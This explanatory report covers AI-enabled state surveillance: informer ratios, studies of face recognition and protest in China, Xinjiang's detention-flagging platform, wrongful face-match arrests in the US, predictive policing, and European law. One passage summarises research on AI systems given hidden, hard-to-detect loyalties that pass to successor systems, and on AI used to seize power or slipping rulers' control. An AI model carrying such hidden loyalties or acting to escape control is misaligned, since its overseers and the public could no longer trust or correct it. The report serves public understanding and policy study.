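Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, illustrates the third step by imagining police officers on every block, in every park and in every store, noting what people wear and who they are with. Nobody would pay for that many officers, but software could do much of the watching.

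### How many people repression takes

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual example for the first premise. It had more than 91,000 full-time employees by 1988, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files after the state collapsed. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informers at about 189,000 in 1989. In a country of 16.4 million people, that was one employee or informer for every 59 East Germans. The same proportion of today's US population would be nearly six million people, whereas the FBI employs fewer than 40,000.

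The Stasi had to persuade or frighten each informer into helping. Some believed in the cause or hoped for a better job, and others were afraid to refuse. Money was less of a limit. The Bundesarchiv's *The Official Employees of the MfS* reports that the Stasi had largely escaped the state's normal budget planning, and that from 1968 it added more than 3,200 employees a year on average. A ruler who cares enough about surveillance can evidently pay for a lot of it, at least for a while.

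China has far fewer secret police for its size than East Germany had. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, told The Diplomat (2024) that China's domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, but would have 8.4 million if it matched the Stasi's ratio of agents to population. The comparison is rough, because the Stasi also spied abroad and checked passports, and China's two million uniformed police do some of the surveillance.

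Writing in China Leadership Monitor, Pei calls labour and organisation, rather than technology, the backbone of China's surveillance system, because the technology has many blind spots and someone still has to check where the people on police watch lists are. He estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, which is close to the Stasi's proportion. That estimate excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit.

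Pei's evidence weighs heavily against the idea that by the early 2020s AI had replaced the people who make repression work. It is less informative about what language models could replace, because his estimates predate the models' wide use.

### When people refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the second premise. A government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Protest and the threat of revolution also restrain it. AI could weaken both restraints if it did much of the security forces' work and let the state predict and stop unrest before it grew.

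American history gives this premise mixed support. Officials who were ready to resign got President Bush to change his wiretapping programme, and Snowden exposed the bulk collection of phone records. But FBI agents ran COINTELPRO for fifteen years, and telegraph companies handed over messages for thirty years, after asking the Attorney General to protect them from lawsuits. Whether people refuse seems to depend partly on the legal consequences they face, so protecting officers from lawsuits and prosecution may also make them less likely to refuse.

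Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone who helps to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and they might pass it on to the systems they help to build.
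- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computers.

They recommend testing AI systems for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single person controls the most capable ones. The first route requires AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials as well as analysts, which is a much stronger assumption than cheap tracking. No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument relies on forecasts about AI and on what helped or stopped past coups.

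*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about authoritarian states, predicting that AI will make them less secure in the long run. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, because rulers will be unable to predict or punish autonomous systems. It also expects rulers to face growing numbers of citizens whose work AI has made unnecessary. This gives dictators good reason to be wary of relying on AI, but it is less reassuring for the public. A ruler could do a lot of damage before discovering that the systems were unreliable, and systems that escape a ruler's control might not treat the public any better.

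### Face recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested part of the argument with Chinese data. They combined 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database that software compiles from news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, public security agencies bought from companies that make face-recognition software.

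They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes and for local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means about 18 extra incidents were associated with about 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter.

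Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on days with unrest elsewhere in China but has no obvious influence on software contracts. They found a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38, when they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted. That estimate depends somewhat on how the method randomly splits the data. Across a hundred different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison.

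The researchers also tested whether the software reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less software would be misleading. The researchers instead compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each. One standard deviation more face-recognition software cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Software and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half or more, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Software bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security also made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered rather than a general enthusiasm for technology.

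These results are weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The margin of error on the one-quarter reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. Only a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, although the results were similar for each type. Unlike the weather, the amount of software a police force owns is not random, and a force that bought more may also have done other things to prevent unrest. The researchers found that neither changes in police hiring nor officials' hopes of promotion explained the pattern, but changes in informer networks would be harder to rule out.

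Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. China's domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR (2024), and the increase began more than twenty years before the contracts in their data.

Their evidence on staff is most relevant to the third premise. Police forces that had bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. So the software replaced some labour, mainly on patrol, but the police still needed people to act on its results.

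The researchers also found that the purchases helped the industry. Companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, in the two years after their first contract with police in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, which could make the same tools easier for other governments to buy.

### From Xinjiang to Amsterdam

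Contract statistics don't show how police use the tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) used technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reports to examine six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, Russia and China.

The most extreme was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. The government justified it as a security measure after a series of deadly attacks. It combines fingerprints and other biometric data with medical records, electricity use, phone data, movements and sales of second-hand cars. Officials can add reports that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Cameras feed the platform, and some use software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

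This system uses AI for collection and recognition, but investigators who studied the platform found that it used fairly simple rules to flag people for detention. A classified Chinese bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the detention camps, and arrested 706 more.

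Computers could produce such a list in a week, which would have been nearly impossible for human investigators. But police had to find and detain the people on it, and guards had to hold them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang had advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017. In this case AI let a large police force target more people, and the force grew as well.

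Moscow's Sfera facial recognition system began as a way to pay metro fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Residents who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had taken place. Police presumably could have found these people anyway, but with the cameras they knew when and where to find them.

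Human staff can also stay in place without acting as a check. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets, and says that analysts checked each one against the military's rules and international law. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was male, although the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If those reports are right, analysts had too little time to find reasons to object.

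Language models have begun to take over office work of this kind. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned a group of users who had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social-media monitoring tool and to analyse screenshots announcing Uyghur rights protests. They had also used it to write promotional material in which they said that the tool's reports went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad. The case shows only that some people tried to use ChatGPT for this work. OpenAI could cut them off because they depended on its service, but it could not have done so if they had run a model on their own computers.

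### People who hold themselves back

Surveillance can also reduce opposition without arrests if people who think they are being watched avoid certain subjects or meetings. In *Laird v. Tatum* the Supreme Court refused to hear a complaint based on this "chilling effect" alone. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect.

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, between January 2012 and August 2014. Visits had been rising until the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, when they fell abruptly by at least a fifth, and they kept falling afterwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), found that after the stories appeared, people in the United States and 40 of its trading partners searched Google less for terms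 that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Interest in terrorism was unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which may account for some of the fall on Wikipedia. The studies also measured a reaction to news about surveillance, since the NSA had been collecting the data for years without any such effect. People hold back only if they know or suspect they are being watched, so a government that wants this effect has a reason to publicize its cameras.

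More recent work has looked at countries where being noticed is more dangerous. Daragh Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met or trusted. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they show effects on organising and friendship that counts of page views would miss.

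### What rulers learn, and what democracies do

Fear may also mislead the ruler. Frightened people hide their opinions, so software trained on what they say and do is trained partly on pretence. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that machine learning can make this worse in authoritarian countries, because it reinforces officials' existing beliefs and there is no free press or fair election to correct them. East Germany lends this argument some support, since the Stasi's 280,000 employees and informers did not save the government in 1989.

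Their objection is stronger for some errors than for others. The ruler may lose power if a system overlooks real discontent, especially among people close to the ruler. But if it flags thousands of harmless people, as in Xinjiang, they suffer for the mistake and the ruler may not mind. Bad data can therefore make a government more brutal as well as less secure.

Another objection is that democracies use the same tools without turning into dictatorships. Amsterdam built a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. Tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and the city scrapped it after a series of audits. Sania and colleagues answer that they found weak safeguards in democracies too. For example, police who search Flock's database often give reasons too vague for anyone to check. But they chose the six systems partly because these could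 be used for surveillance or prediction, and left for later work the features that might prevent abuse. Their comparison can show how abuse happens in a democracy, but not how often it happens or whether it leads to anything worse.

The four-step argument is consistent with the Amsterdam example, because its conclusion applies only where the law supplies no other limit. Examples of democracies whose checks still work therefore do little to refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be a country that weakened its courts and watchdogs, adopted these tools widely and had no more abuse than before.

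Cheaper surveillance also has benefits. a16z describes a neighbourhood where police made an arrest within hours of a break-in because residents could see every car that had passed through that night. The story comes from an investor, but the Brown University case shows that the cameras can help with much more serious crimes. The shortage of officers that protected people from surveillance also left many burglaries unsolved, and cheaper police work would help the victims.

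One way to keep the benefits would be to limit the number of searches instead of banning a tool. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Search and Seizure Budgets* (2023) proposes legal caps on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. Like a shortage of staff, a cap would make police save their searches for the most important cases. It would need a sensible definition of a single search, since the Texas officers who looked for one woman searched 83,000 cameras at once. And where courts hold that looking up a license plate isn't a search, the cap wouldn't limit those lookups.

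## Face recognition and crime prediction in police work, 2016 to 2026

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's cap would probably not limit face searches either, because American courts have generally not treated comparing a photograph with a database as a Fourth Amendment search. Police can usually try to identify a stranger from a photograph without a judge's approval.

In 2016, Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology found that at least 26 states let police run face recognition searches against driving-licence and ID photographs. From this the center estimated that police networks held pictures of one in two American adults, according to the Innocence Project's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong*. Most of these people were included only because they had applied for a licence. Other networks use mug shots, in which Black Americans are over-represented because police arrest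 them at a disproportionate rate.

### How a face search works

1. An officer submits a photograph, often a frame from a security camera.
2. Software finds the face in it, then rotates and scales the face to a standard position.
3. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on millions of photographs so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists.
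4. The computer compares this template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. It returns the people who score above a set threshold, or just the top twenty or fifty.
6. Someone looks at these candidates and decides whether any of them is worth investigating.

If the software returns the top fifty whatever their scores, officers get fifty candidates even when the culprit isn't in the database at all.

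The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A rate of one in a million is very safe when an officer compares one suspect with one photograph, but searching 200 million photographs at that rate should produce about 200 wrong candidates. For a database of N photographs and a false match rate of f, the expected number of wrong candidates is N × f, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

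| False match rate | Wrong candidates expected from 200 million photographs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.02 | 2% |

Relatives, and people of the same age, sex and ethnic background, tend to get higher similarity scores when compared with each other, so some people will have many more near-doubles than others. The table does not reflect this because it is based on the assumption that all strangers are equally alike.

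Raising the score required for a match removes wrong candidates, but it can also remove the right one if a blurred photograph lowers that person's score. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) compares this with medicine, where developers openly weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed infection, and doctors then examine the patient. Police have no comparable system of professional standards and review.

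How far officers should trust a candidate depends on the match threshold, the size of the database and how well the software handles photographs like theirs. Suppose that the database holds 200 million photographs, that the culprit is in it half the time, that the software finds him in 90 percent of those cases, and that the false match rate is one in a billion. An average search then returns 0.45 right candidates and 0.2 wrong ones, so about three candidates in ten are innocent. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, more than four in five are. Courts have never defined probable cause as a percentage, and a match at the lower rate might be enough for an arrest. But officers can't tell which kind of match they have unless they know these three facts about the search.

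Human checks on the software's matches are also weaker than they seem. The software picks out the people in the database who most resemble the person in the picture, so an innocent candidate is likely to look like the culprit. A witness who later sees that candidate in a photo lineup can easily mistake them for the culprit too.

### What the accuracy tests measure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face-recognition software from around the world. In 2018 it reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4 percent in 2014. Developers have improved their software since then.

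In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms for differences between demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, many falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of American mug shots, Black women had the highest rate of false matches. The size of the gap varied a lot, and some of the most accurate search algorithms showed almost none, so it still matters a great deal which product a police force buys. If the false match rate is ten times higher for one group at the same threshold, a search that would return two wrong candidates for someone outside the group would return twenty for someone in it, using the same database.

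Most of NIST's photographs are mug shots, visa pictures and images from border posts, in which people face the camera in decent light. Ceiling cameras in shops produce much worse images. Aman Bhatta and colleagues (2024) blurred the submitted photographs and lowered their resolution to imitate surveillance video, and found that both changes could greatly increase the number of wrong identifications. In these conditions the gap between men and women was larger than the gap between Black and white people. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) cites the work in a brief to an Ohio appeals court.

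The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police forces allows only face recognition algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy in every demographic group, but lets each department set the percentage. This should keep out the worst software, but a detective can't judge from a good score on mug shots how far to trust a match from a bank's security video.

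### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him overnight because software had matched him to a shoplifter on a boutique's security video. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) opens with what Williams told detectives when they showed him the pictures: "No, this is not me." Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a photo lineup that directly followed one.

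The ACLU of Georgia describes a Ms Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States to report being arrested because of a false face recognition match. She spent six months in jail in a Maryland case. The ACLU accuses police there of hiding their use of face recognition from the court when they applied for the warrant. The alleged concealment suggests that fourteen is an undercount, because people can't report a false match if nobody tells them about it.

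A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 examined eight such arrests. Seven of the eight people were Black, and police did not check alibis in six cases and did not collect key evidence in five, according to Fortune (2025). Some officers wrote of a "100% match". The Post also obtained sufficiently detailed arrest records from 23 police agencies. Nearly two-thirds of these agencies had arrested people without any independent evidence after the software identified them, according to the text in the AI Incident Database.

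Some of those people were guilty, including one who later pleaded guilty. Eight or fourteen known mistakes is also a small number among many thousands of searches, though nobody knows the true error rate. The Post's evidence on how police investigate is more worrying, because an officer who doesn't check a suspect's alibi will not discover the error when the software is wrong.

Face recognition errors have continued to lead to arrests despite better software. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, more than 1,200 miles from her home, according to *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* (Underhill, 2026).

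Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side, accuses police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". The defendants include Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose officers also wrongly pursued a 38-year-old father. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the father lost $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived.

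Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct match. In a Cleveland murder case, officers had video of the killing and separate video of a man they thought fitted the killer's description. They used Clearview, a search engine built on photographs from the internet, to identify the man in the second video as Qeyeon Tolbert, and got a warrant to search his girlfriend's home. Futurism's *Panopticon Problems* explains that the officers guessed the two videos showed the same man, and that the software did nothing to connect them. A trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search. NACDL filed its April 2026 brief in this case.

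### The Osorio ruling

The Post's records included four arrests that police in Florence, Kentucky, made on uncorroborated matches. The most important ruling so far on whether officers must pay damages for such arrests involves the same department.

After someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank, Detective Ryan Kilmer used face recognition on the bank's video, which matched the man to Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Kilmer got a warrant, and police arrested and jailed Osorio in January 2025. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters, dates the arrest to 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

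Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint cites the department's policy, under which a face match can give officers a lead but can't establish identity on its own. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio.

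Immunity failed here, unlike in Charles Rehberg's email case, because the rules were long established. An arrest requires probable cause, and an officer may not get a warrant by leaving out facts that would have led the judge to refuse it.

The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, and Kilmer may still produce evidence that he did more to check the match. He can also appeal the denial of immunity before any trial. In a similar Michigan case, Porcha Woodruff sued after Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Once the evidence was in, a federal judge ruled for the detective before trial, in an *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

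The detective in Woodruff's case also had evidence from the victim, who had picked Woodruff out of a photo lineup. If courts accept such an identification as corroboration, police can meet Meredith's standard by showing a witness the face that the software chose. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams closes this gap only in that city. A New Jersey bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants had cleared a committee when Meredith ruled.

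### Do face searches reduce violent crime?

Face recognition searches help police. New York's police department received 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders. A possible match is only a lead, but in many of those cases detectives may have had no other. Defence lawyers have also used the software, as in Florida in 2022, when Clearview helped find a witness who cleared a man charged over a fatal car crash.

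Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied whether police use of face recognition affected crime, using figures from 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that homicide and other serious violence fell in cities whose police adopted it, relative to cities that had not, and that racial gaps in arrests for violent crime did not grow. In a 2022 study of a larger group of cities, some of the same researchers had reported that police forces using the technology had wider gaps between Black and white arrest rates.

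The 2024 study compares the change in each city after adoption with the change over the same years in cities without the technology. This removes the effects of national trends and of permanent differences between cities. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is doubtful here. Police may buy new tools when violence is unusually high, and violence often falls back from a peak anyway. A force that buys face recognition may also be buying cameras or hiring analysts at the same time, and statistical adjustments account only for measured factors. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around part of this problem in China, but the American study had no equivalent.

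Classifying cities only by whether they have the technology is also crude, because one department may run thousands of searches a year and another a few dozen. A more direct test would be whether the software helps police solve more of the cases in which they have a usable photograph. The finding is plausible and should shift opinion a little towards the police, but it doesn't show how many murders the software would prevent in a given city. Crime figures also don't measure the harm to someone like Osorio.

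### Mobile Fortify

A detective who searches for a face has time to check the result before arresting anyone. Since 2025, agents of ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have been able to point a phone at someone in the street and get a name within seconds. Their app, Mobile Fortify, compares the face with about 200 million images and can return a date of birth, a likely nationality and any deportation order. Police in London also scan faces in the street, but their software compares passers-by with a list of wanted people.

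In a January 2026 lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used a face recognition app more than 100,000 times. If one use in a thousand gave the wrong name, that would be about 100 wrong identifications. According to department documents that 404 Media published, people cannot decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. At airports, by contrast, Customs and Border Protection says it deletes citizens' photographs within 12 hours.

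The department defends the app as a lawful way to verify identity and immigration status. It says it deliberately set a high matching threshold, that the app searches only limited CBP immigration data, and that it doesn't scrape social media or other public sources. Judging by the table above, a high threshold is the right safeguard, but the department has not published the number. An agent's photograph of a co-operative person at arm's length is much better than a frame from a ceiling camera. However, 404 Media reported testimony in an Oregon case that the app had given two different names for the same woman.

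How agents act on a match matters more than the error rate. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If agents do this, no human checks the match, and citizens lose their best means of correcting an error.

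A 2023 department directive barred officers from using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement. It disappeared from public view soon after President Trump's second term began, according to a Wired report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. The department may not have repealed the rule, but outsiders can no longer hold agents to it.

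Someone misidentified by an ICE agent is also in a weaker legal position than Osorio, who could sue a city detective under Section 1983. That law doesn't cover federal officers. Protection may become even more uneven, because ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand local agencies access to a face-scanning app that checks immigration status, according to a June report by Cox (2026), *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) argues that the technology is too unproven to share this way. Local officers who misuse it could at least be sued under Section 1983, unless a court decides that they were acting as federal agents.

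### Predicting crime

Police use face search to identify people after a crime. Prediction software is meant to identify, in advance, people who may become involved in violence or places where crime is likely.

In 2013, Chicago's police listed 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to become involved in a shooting, partly because of their links to earlier victims. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the research institute RAND compared them with similar people who were not listed. They reported in 2016 that those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but that police were more likely to arrest them for one. Officers had little guidance on how to use the list, and seem to have treated it partly as a set of suspects. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The department had dropped the programme by the time the city's inspector general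 criticised it in January 2020.

The best-known place-based system was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which marked small squares on a map as likely crime locations for each police shift. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the system's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

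Even a useful forecast would usually miss, because crime is rare on any one block in any one shift, and patrols might have prevented some of the predicted crimes. A fairer test is whether the software does better than an experienced analyst. In trials that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and patrols based on its forecasts were associated with 7.4 percent less crime in Los Angeles. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. The gains also depended on officers going to the predicted squares, and a Plainfield captain told The Markup that his department had hardly used the software.

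Police records show where police have looked as well as where crime happens. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a version of PredPol's published algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers to Black neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white ones, although surveys suggested similar drug use. New arrests would then have reinforced later predictions. PredPol said it excluded drug arrests for this reason. This bias is smaller for crimes that victims report.

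Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and another police technology company, SoundThinking, took on some of its staff and patents. Crime prediction has since moved towards the behaviour of individuals. According to a 404 Media investigation of September 2026, quoted by Cushing in *probable cause*, Border Patrol runs secretive units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. The agency has defended its related use of plate readers as a way to spot threats and disrupt criminal networks. Smugglers do move money and drive in unusual patterns, but so do many other people, and no evaluation of the units has been published like those done in Chicago and Plainfield.

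Two old rulings, *Miller* on bank records and *Whren v. United States* (1996), make this possible without a judge's approval. In *Whren*, the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car whatever the real motive. Almost every driver commits a small traffic offence sooner or later. If the officer's report begins with the offence, the driver's lawyer may never learn that a prediction came first.

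## European limits on police AI, 2018 to 2026

European courts, unlike most American courts, treat a face search as an interference with private life, even if the computer deletes the result at once, so the government has to justify it. Since 2025 the European Union has also regulated the software and banned some police uses of it.

### The human rights test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The Convention is a treaty among 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. A government may interfere with private life only if it meets three conditions:

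1. The interference has a basis in law. The rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use them, and must protect people against arbitrary use.
2. It serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting national security.
3. It is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it meets a real need and is in proportion to that need.

Governments seldom fail the second condition, so most cases turn on the other two.

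Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, and others complained to the European Court of Human Rights after Snowden's documents showed that British intelligence was intercepting internet traffic in bulk. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, they did not have to prove that their own messages had been intercepted. The court ruled against Britain in 2018, and its Grand Chamber did so again in 2021.

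The Grand Chamber accepted bulk interception as a way to find unknown threats but required independent supervision from beginning to end. British law had failed in three ways. A minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and staff could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. Britain had already passed a new law requiring judicial commissioners to approve such warrants as well. The court found nothing wrong with Britain's rules for receiving material from the NSA. One dissenting judge thought the ruling had opened the gates to mass surveillance in Europe.

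*Bridges* (2020) applied the test to live face recognition, in which cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest outside an arms fair. England's Court of Appeal ruled for him on the first condition, because the rules let officers decide whom to put on the list and where to put the cameras. The police had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

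But the judges thought the scans were proportionate. They reasoned that a negligible effect on Bridges did not become more serious because the cameras had scanned many other people. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the worry about cheap surveillance, which is mostly about how many people are watched. The finding also meant that police could largely solve their legal problem by writing a better policy.

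In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition on a peaceful protester. Nikolay Glukhin had ridden the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for holding a one-man demonstration without notice. Russia did not say whether officers had used face recognition, but the judges inferred that they had because nothing else explained how police had found him so fast. The judges doubted that Russian law regulated the technology well enough, but they based the ruling on proportionality, finding no pressing need to use such an intrusive tool on someone who had endangered nobody.

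### What the EU's AI Act forbids

These cases took years, and each began only after the surveillance had happened. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules in advance. Many of them bind the companies that sell the software as well as the police who use it.

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions where it is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
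- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even when an exception to the EU ban on live facial recognition applies, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop and delete everything. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally because of a match alone, which is close to what Detroit agreed to after the arrest of Robert Williams. A country must also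 pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The police bans don't bind Denmark and largely don't bind Ireland, because both have opt-outs from EU policing law.

The Act also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban a lot. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A system that rated people only by whom they knew would probably be illegal, but a police force that added arrest records, as Chicago's did, could at least argue that its system was legal. PredPol's maps would fall outside the ban because they rated places. The Act separately bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

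The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and this exclusion also covers private contractors. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), argues that this conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that governments escape EU law only when they act without involving private companies. She also points out that a system used for both spying and ordinary policing must still comply with the Act, and that data protection law still applies if the data first came from a company. But EU countries have no shared working definition of national security, and the court's distinction between a serious, foreseeable threat and the general risk of crime is hard to apply when designing software.

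### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act, which became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation did not change the police bans, but it added two unrelated ones, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children, which took effect on 2 December. It also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most of the AI that police use to investigate people. These systems are legal but come with duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

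| Police use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public | Banned, with three exceptions | February 2025 |
| Predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone | Banned | February 2025 |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk, needs a link to a crime or threat, or a missing person, and often outside approval | December 2027, previously August 2026 |
| The same, with a model already on the market by then | As above | August 2030, unless its design changes significantly |

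The deadline in the last row depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a police force could buy more copies of an old, unchanged product in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply. The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late. In the meantime, police must still follow a 2016 EU directive that allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

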